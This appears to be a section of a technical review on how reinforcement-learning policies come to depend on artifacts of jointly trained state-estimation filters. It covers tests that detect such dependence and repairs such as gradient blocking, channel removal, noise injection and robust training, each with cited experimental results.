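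Korkmaz's method offers a way to check whether a shift changes what the policy responds to. Let G be the main sensitive direction under normal conditions, L the matrix it came from and G′ the main direction after the shift. The comparison is

Λ = G′ᵀ L G′ / Gᵀ L G

which is 1 if the direction has not changed and can be as low as 0. Korkmaz first repeated the normal runs to measure ordinary variation. The repeat gave 0.99 in the game Freeway but only 0.49 in Pong. Small image changes designed to mislead the policy then gave 0.95 and 0.04. Without the repeat, a tester might take a value of 0.49 in Pong as evidence of a change.

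A value near 1 does not rule out dependence on an artifact either. The two-door policy that follows the variance fails because it is just as sensitive to the variance after the lighting changes.

Shifts can find only the dependences that someone thinks to test. Shifting one condition at a time can also miss a policy that uses two redundant cues, such as lighting and floor colour, if either is enough for it to succeed. Shifting two conditions together can reveal this, but ten conditions make 45 pairs, so a team may have to test only the most plausible combinations. Failure under a shift is not always evidence of dependence on an artifact. No filter can estimate the state from camera images taken in complete darkness, so the tester should compare the policy's drop in performance with that of a reference policy under the same shift.

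### Compare the predicted return with the actual one

Many training methods estimate the policy's return with a value network or a world model. The team records this estimate at the start of each episode and subtracts the actual return from it. A positive average difference means the policy did worse than predicted.

Comparing the predicted success rate with the observed one does not require true states and can continue in deployment. In the two-door example, the predicted rate is 90%. If the real rate were also 90%, the chance of six or fewer successes in ten episodes would be only about 1%. In a building with equal lighting, that chance is about 83%. Small gaps take many more episodes to detect, and measuring a success rate near 90% to within two points takes almost 900.

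Under the training conditions, this test misses the two-door artifact because the policy succeeds in 90% of episodes, as predicted. The test works better when the prediction comes from a world model with a flaw that the real environment lacks, as in Ha and Schmidhuber's video game experiment.

A positive gap can also occur without any filter artifact, because learned value estimates are often too high, as Spieler and Behnke noted for TD-MPC2. Subtracting the gap under training conditions from the gap in the new environment removes the part of this error that is the same in both. Estimates that are too low can hide a real loss.

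Comparing the policy that follows the variance with the one that follows the mean gives a more specific result. The value estimates from the training buildings are 90% for the first and 80% for the second, but under equal lighting the actual rates are 50% and 80%. This reversed ranking matches the definition of exploitability in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, but it doesn't show whether the filter, the policy or the value estimate caused it.

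### Plant an artifact to check the tests

A team can check its tests by running them on a second system trained with a planted artifact. Makonnen and colleagues did this for a leakage estimator and found that its scores detected planted leakage, but their data were for classification, with no filter, policy or sequence of actions. The accuracy of leakage scores on a jointly trained filter therefore still has to be inferred.

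In a simulator, the planted artifact could be the lighting at the two doors. If the lighting matches the correct door in 90% of episodes, the leakage should be about 0.36 bits, and shuffling the variance should cut success by 40 points. If the lighting matches in only 60%, the leakage should be about 0.02 bits, and shuffling should have no effect on a well-trained policy, which should follow the more reliable mean. A test that misses the strong artifact is too weak or faulty, and a large reported loss for the weak artifact is a false positive.

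The planted artifact should resemble the suspected one, because tests that find a planted lighting artifact may still miss a filter that becomes too certain during long episodes. The next table lists the artifacts each test can find and those it can miss.

| Test | Artifacts it can find | Artifacts it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hold out a policy, environment or period | Cues that differ between the groups | Cues that all the groups share |
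| Innovation whiteness and NIS | Wrong noise settings and many errors in the motion model | Constant sensor bias; accurate variances that give away the right action |
| NEES | Overconfidence, underconfidence and bias in the state estimate | Errors that cancel in the average; any signal in a consistent output |
| Resample one channel | A signal in a channel separate from the main estimate | A signal mixed into the mean or repeated in several channels |
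| Swap the filter | Quirks specific to one filter | Quirks that the replacement shares |
| Estimate leakage | Extra information about the right action, used or not | Information already in the reference, or too complex for the estimator |
| Shift the environment | Dependence on the condition that changes, including signals mixed into the mean | Dependence on conditions that nobody changes |
| Change the regime after different numbers of observations | Certainty that grows with the length of the episode | Cues unrelated to the length of the history |
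| Compare predicted and actual return | Exploited errors in a world model, and losses in a new environment | Artifacts that still work where the team tests |

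## Reducing the dependence and checking the repair

Once a test has shown that the policy depends on an artifact of the filter, engineers can change which losses train the filter, what the policy receives, or which data the two train on. The evidence for these repairs comes from studies of related systems, such as image encoders, robot policies without a filter, and explicit estimators trained only on a state loss. None of these studies repaired a filter trained jointly with a policy that had been shown to exploit the filter's artifact.

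### Block the task gradient

The most direct repair treats the filter's output z as a constant when differentiating the task loss. This removes the term ∂L/∂a · ∂g/∂z · ∂f/∂φ from the filter's update. The policy still learns from z, but the task loss can no longer change how the filter computes it. The filter then needs another loss, which can be a state loss or, if there are no state labels, a loss computed from the observations alone.

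Stooke, Lee and colleagues (2021) tested this on image encoders in *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning*, when most researchers trained the encoder and the policy together on reward. They trained their encoder without any gradient from the policy. Given one image, the encoder had to pick out from a batch the image that came a few steps later in the same episode.

The separated encoder matched or beat joint training in all six simulated control tasks and in five of eight Atari games. It did worse in games such as Breakout and Space Invaders, where training the encoder on both losses worked better. In a maze task it fell slightly behind until Stooke and colleagues trained it more often on scenes from rewarding episodes, which let reward influence the encoder again, through the choice of data instead of the gradient. These results show how blocking the gradient affects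 in-sample performance, but they don't measure reliance on artifacts, and the encoder processes single images rather than combining observations over time as a filter does.

Researchers have since applied the same separation to explicit estimators. Röstel and colleagues trained the policy for their tactile robot hand alongside an estimator that learned only from a state loss. *Learning a Shape-Conditioned Agent for Purely Tactile In-Hand Manipulation of Various Objects* (2024) and *Composing Dextrous Grasping and In-hand Manipulation* (2025) reuse the scheme.

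The policy can still use an artifact that is already in the estimator's output after the gradient into the estimator is blocked, because the policy's own gradient, ∂L/∂a · ∂g/∂θ, stays the same. In the two-door example, the policy still follows the variance.

The policy can also influence the estimator through the data it collects. Röstel and colleagues trained an estimator on the movements of a policy that received the true state. For a cube, the estimator's average error was 0.09 radians while the policy received the true state, but 0.24 radians once it received the estimate instead. They suggest that the estimator may have learned to infer the cube's position from the policy's commands, which were based on the true position. They also suggest that the policy may have behaved differently with imperfect input.

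### Give rare cases more weight

Suau's remedy for policy confounding also changes the gradient, but still lets it reach the filter. Policy-gradient methods multiply the update for each sampled action by a weight. This weight can be the action's value Q or its advantage A, which is Q minus the average value V of the agent's situation.

Suppose the agent's representation Φ keeps only its location. V is then an average over all states at that location, weighted by how often the policy visits them. Let p be the probability of the sampled state and action given Φ, and let Q̃ be the average value of all the other state–action pairs with the same Φ. Then V = pQ + (1 − p)Q̃, so

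A = Q − V = (1 − p)(Q − Q̃)

The factor 1 − p shrinks the update for anything the policy does almost every time and leaves the update nearly at full size for anything it rarely does. The table gives both weights for continuing to the door from location 6 in Key2Door.

| Probability of the optimal action | Value, with key | Advantage, with key | Value, no key | Advantage, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
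| 0.5 | 1 | 0.305 | 0 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.040 | 0 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.006 | 0 | −0.994 |

With plain values, every routine success pushes the agent towards the door at full strength, while walking there without the key has weight 0, so the agent learns nothing from that mistake. Using advantages instead gives the routine success almost no weight and the rare mistake almost full weight.

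With unlimited data, weighting by plain values or by advantages gives the same average gradient, because subtracting V does not change the expectation. The gradients can differ in small batches, where every sample at location 6 may come from an agent that has the key. Training on plain values then keeps reinforcing walking on, and the network can lose its response to the key. This would also explain why PPO's usual rescaling of advantages undoes their benefit, since it enlarges a batch of tiny advantages to a standard size. Larger batches helped agents trained on plain values in Key2Door and Diversion, but had little effect in the T-Maze.

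In PPO, the remedy only requires switching off the rescaling, although engineers often use it to keep training stable. Suau tested the remedy in the same three small grids and offers no guarantee that it works elsewhere. The formula's derivation also requires Q to come at least partly from observed returns, so it fails if a network estimates Q from the same incomplete representation.

Weighting can't help with a case that never occurs, and a good policy hardly ever reaches location 6 without the key. The remedy also wouldn't help in the two-door example, because the lighting is the better cue in the training data, so the average gradient still favours it.

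### Remove or blur a channel

If an input channel offers the policy a shortcut, engineers can withhold that channel. In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) withheld a robot's readings of its own position. They recorded people steering a robot arm to put a pen into a holder on a table 80 cm high, and used the recordings to fine-tune π₀, a large pretrained robot policy. They then changed the table's height. The figures are successes in 30 trials.

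| Policy's input | 72 cm | 80 cm (training) | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras and position readings | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| The same, readings shifted by hand to match the table | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| The same, random noise of up to 5 cm on the height reading | 24 | 30 | 11 |
| Cameras only, ordinary wrist camera | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Cameras only, two wide-angle wrist cameras | 30 | 30 | 29 |

The second row shows that the fault was in this channel, because correcting it alone restored full performance. Removing the channel did not lower average in-sample success on the LIBERO simulation benchmark, which was 93.8% with the readings and 94.5% without them.

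The repair depended on two conditions. First, the policy had to command movements relative to the gripper's current position. When it commanded absolute positions or joint angles instead, it failed at every new height, even without the readings. Second, the cameras had to show everything relevant to the task. Without any wrist camera, average success at the new heights was only 22%.

Zhao and colleagues also tried keeping the readings and recording more varied data, at table heights from 75 to 84 cm. Success at the two test heights reached only 12%, and they conclude that the readings inherently limit generalisation.

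Jung and Park (2026), in *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation*, had more success with varied data. Their simulated humanoid had to pick up an apple with the nearer hand, but from some starting poses it chose the wrong hand. Adding training data around one weak pose raised success there from 30% to 75%.

The two findings may be compatible. Jung and Park added poses close to the one they tested, whereas Zhao and colleagues tested heights outside the range they had added. New data may fill gaps in the training range without extending it. A changed pose also changes the humanoid's camera images, so the fault there may not lie only in the position readings.

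Both studies used imitation learning, and the channel carried sensor readings instead of a learned filter's output. With a jointly trained filter, the engineer would also have to block the task gradient to keep a hidden signal from reappearing in the mean. The policy also can no longer use the channel for legitimate purposes.

Noise is a milder option. *MIMIC-MJX* (2025), which trains simulated animal bodies to imitate recorded movements, multiplies the body readings by random factors during training to reduce overfitting to them. Too little noise leaves the dependence in place. In the two-door example, suppose training flips the variance between high and low in a fraction q of episodes. The variance then indicates the correct door in 90 − 80q percent of episodes. With q = 0.1, it is still right 82% of the time, so the policy still uses it instead of the mean. The policy switches to the mean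 only when q exceeds 0.125, because the variance is then right less often than the mean, which is right 80% of the time.

### Train the policy on the estimator's errors

In *Learning Visuotactile Estimation and Control for Non-prehensile Manipulation under Occlusions*, Del Aguila Ferrandis, Moura and Vijayakumar (2024) used staged training to teach a policy to cope with its estimator's errors. Their robot pushes a box to a target in episodes of at most 20 seconds, and something often blocks its camera for about 10 seconds at a time. While the camera is blocked, the estimator has to rely on the forces the robot senses.

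The estimator's training data came from a policy trained on the true state and saved in 300 versions, from untrained to expert. These versions produced 750,000 trajectories, with the aim of keeping the estimator from working only for one style of pushing. A new policy was then trained by reinforcement learning on the finished estimator's output.

| Policy | Success |
|---|---|
| Trained on the true state, estimator added afterwards | 83% |
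| Trained on the estimated state | 92% |
| Trained on the estimated state and its uncertainty | 94% |
| Trained on the output of a less accurate estimator | 64% |
| Imitation of the true-state policy, no separate estimator | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning, no separate estimator | 12% |

The policy in the third row changed the side of the box it pushed 4.2 times per episode, compared with 2.7 for a policy that could always see the box. Touching a perpendicular side reveals more about the box's position. On a real robot, the third-row policy succeeded in 19 of 20 runs with naturally occurring camera gaps and in 7 of 10 with the camera blocked throughout.

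The network in the last row had no explicit filter and no state loss, so its 12% mainly reflects how hard it is to learn estimation from reward alone. The result doesn't show that joint training leads to exploited artifacts.

Röstel and colleagues separate the benefit of a better estimator from the benefit of a better policy. Their simulated hand had to turn each object to a given orientation.

| Training | Cube, success | Apple, success | Apple, estimation error (radians) |
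|---|---|---|---|
| Policy receives the true state, even in the test | 99% | 99% | 0.17 |
| Policy and estimator combined only in the test | 73% | 13% | 0.51 |
| Policy frozen, estimator retrained with its estimates in use | 84% | 62% | 0.29 |
| Both trained together, estimator on a state loss | 97% | 84% | 0.22 |

For the apple, retraining the estimator recovered 49 points, and also letting the policy adapt recovered another 22. Training both took a median of 6.5 hours per object on one GPU. An earlier system, described in *Dextrous Tactile In-Hand Manipulation Using a Modular Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2023), performed well only after several separate rounds of fine-tuning.

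This repair can also create the dependence it is meant to reduce, because the policy learns the errors of one estimator. Del Aguila Ferrandis and colleagues believe that the policy without an uncertainty input did almost as well because it had learned implicitly when the estimator was unreliable. The policy's behavior could be sound caution or a response to quirks of that estimator. Testing the policy with an independently trained estimator would help distinguish the two, but neither study reports such a test. Training the policy on several estimators with different training data should make the quirks of any one estimator less useful, though quirks they share would remain.

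### Perturb the intermediate output

Engineers can also add artificial distortions to the intermediate output during training, instead of using real estimation errors. *GHIL-Glue* (Hatch, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2024) does this for robots in which an image model generates a picture of what the scene should look like a few moments later, and a policy chooses actions to get there. The policy trains on real photographs as goals, but in use it receives generated ones, which may have slightly wrong colours, blurred edges or misshapen objects.

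Random cropping and colour changes are a standard way to make image policies robust. The usual method applies the same change to the current image and the goal image, so the two always match in colour and contrast during training. A generated goal image doesn't match the current image in this way, so Hatch and colleagues chose the random changes separately for each image. They also trained a classifier to pick the most useful of several generated goals.

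Together, the two measures improved success by 27% in simulation and 23% on a real robot, compared with the same systems without them. These figures don't show the effect of each distortion separately, and Hatch and colleagues report that the combined improvement is greater than the sum of the improvements from each measure alone.

The policy in this system had never seen the artifacts in training, so they disrupted its behavior rather than giving it something to exploit. For filters, the distortion has to break the relation the policy relies on. For example, multiplying the filter's covariance by a random factor once per episode would hide its absolute level, but a policy could still respond to a rise within the episode.

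### Train for the worst plausible distribution

A designer who can't name the artifact can train against a whole set of possible distributions. Refreshing a simulator's hidden parameters and tuning a filter for uncertain noise are simple precautions of this kind. Wen, Fan and Yang (2026), in *3D-Learning*, apply a more general method to decision-focused learning. The predictor's weights w solve

min over w of max over P in B of E_P[f(y*(ĉ), c)]

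where ĉ is the prediction, y*(ĉ) is the decision an optimiser makes from it, c is the true outcome and f is the cost. B contains every distribution within a budget ε of the training data.

The result depends on how B measures distance. A set based on Kullback–Leibler divergence can only reweight cases that occur in the training data. If the left door was the dim one in every training episode, no reweighting would produce a dim right door. A set based on Wasserstein distance can change the values in those cases, but the available methods for solving the problem may guard against unrealistic values. Wen, Fan and Yang use a diffusion model, a network that generates new data resembling its training data. They repeatedly adjust it to produce data on which the current predictor leads to poor decisions, with a penalty for moving too far from the real data, and then train the predictor on its output.

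Their task was to predict the workload of a language-model service and reserve computing capacity for it. They trained on records of conversations from 2023 and tested on seven datasets, most of which included coding requests or data from 2024. The table gives regret as a fraction of the best achievable result.

| Training | New data from the training source | Average of seven datasets | Worst dataset |
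|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-focused only | 0.130 | 0.363 | 0.683 |
| With Gaussian noise added to the data | 0.095 | 0.292 | 0.564 |
| Wasserstein set | 0.068 | 0.335 | 0.689 |
| Kullback–Leibler set | 0.080 | 0.261 | 0.507 |
| Diffusion model | 0.052 | 0.164 | 0.314 |

Robust training usually sacrifices some performance on the original distribution, but here it improved performance on that distribution too. The plain model may have overfitted its 751 training sequences. If so, part of the gain comes from more varied data and not from protection against the worst case. Replacing the decision loss with squared prediction error made the diffusion method only about 6% worse on average, so the choice of loss mattered much less than the choice of data.

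The method increased training time from 2,100 to 4,900 seconds and graphics memory from less than 35 MB to 6.8 GB, but it needs no extra resources after training. Its results also depend on the budget, ε. A small budget kept the generated data too close to the original to help under a shift, while a large one prepared the predictor for irrelevant cases. Wen, Fan and Yang chose the value that worked best on validation data, but a team that doesn't know what will change may have no suitable validation data. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) presents a method that learns a budget that varies with current conditions. In a portfolio experiment, it performed about as well as a strong fixed-budget method while using a smaller budget on average.

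In the two-door example, worst-case training would favour the mean only if B included buildings where the lighting indicates the correct door less than 80% of the time. If the designer included only buildings where it does so 85% to 95% of the time, the policy would still follow the variance.

### Check the repair

Before changing anything, the team should record the faulty system's in-sample return and test results, and choose at least one test that won't be used to design the repair. After the repair, it reruns the test that found the fault, with the same settings. It then runs the reserved test and reports how much the repair reduced in-sample return.

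The reserved test should cover the places where the signal could have gone. The table shows why, using several repairs to the two-door policy that follows the variance. It assumes that the filter keeps its original mean whenever the engineers block the task gradient. Figures are success rates in percent, except the loss, which is in points.

| Repair | Loss when the tester shuffles the variance | Training lighting | Equal lighting | Reversed lighting |
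|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 90 | 50 | 10 |
| Block the task gradient only | 40 | 90 | 50 | 10 |
| Hide the variance only | 0 | 90 | 50 | 10 |
| Hide the variance and block the gradient | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Flip the variance in 20% of training episodes and block the gradient | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Suppose the team found the fault by shuffling the variance and then hid the variance from the policy, but joint training moved the lighting signal into the mean. The policy still fails in a building with different lighting. The repair appears to have worked because the in-sample return is still 90% and the shuffling test, which covers only the variance, now shows no loss.

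The unchanged return is a warning sign. If an artifact raised the in-sample return by 10 points, removing it should lower the return by about 10 points unless the policy finds a legitimate replacement. Zhao and colleagues' policy found one because it could get the information it needed from the cameras. A repair that leaves the return unchanged may therefore have worked, but the team should be able to say what replaced the lost information.

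The same thing can happen when a leakage score becomes part of the training loss. Suppose the filter has two outputs, each +1 or −1 at random, whose product is +1 whenever the light is dim. Neither output alone reveals anything about the light, so a linear classifier finds no leakage, but a policy network can learn to multiply them. A filter trained to satisfy a linear leakage test could end up encoding the light level this way. The check should therefore use a different, more flexible classifier than the one used in training.

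A repair can also leave a second dependence in place. After Zhao and colleagues removed the position readings and added the wide-angle cameras, their policy succeeded in 98% of trials at the two new table heights. It failed in every trial when they set the table height to 100 cm or moved the pen holder by 20 cm. Removing the overhead camera raised success to 100% in the first of those tests and 80% in the second. The policy with position readings had already failed at smaller changes, so we can't tell from these results whether the repair strengthened the dependence on the overhead view or only exposed it.

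Small samples can make a repair look better than it is. Even 30 successes in 30 trials are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%. If a team tries five repairs that all have a true success rate of 80% and tests each one 30 times, the best will typically score about 88%. The team should measure the chosen repair again on new episodes and report the success rate for the worst building or starting pose as well as the average.
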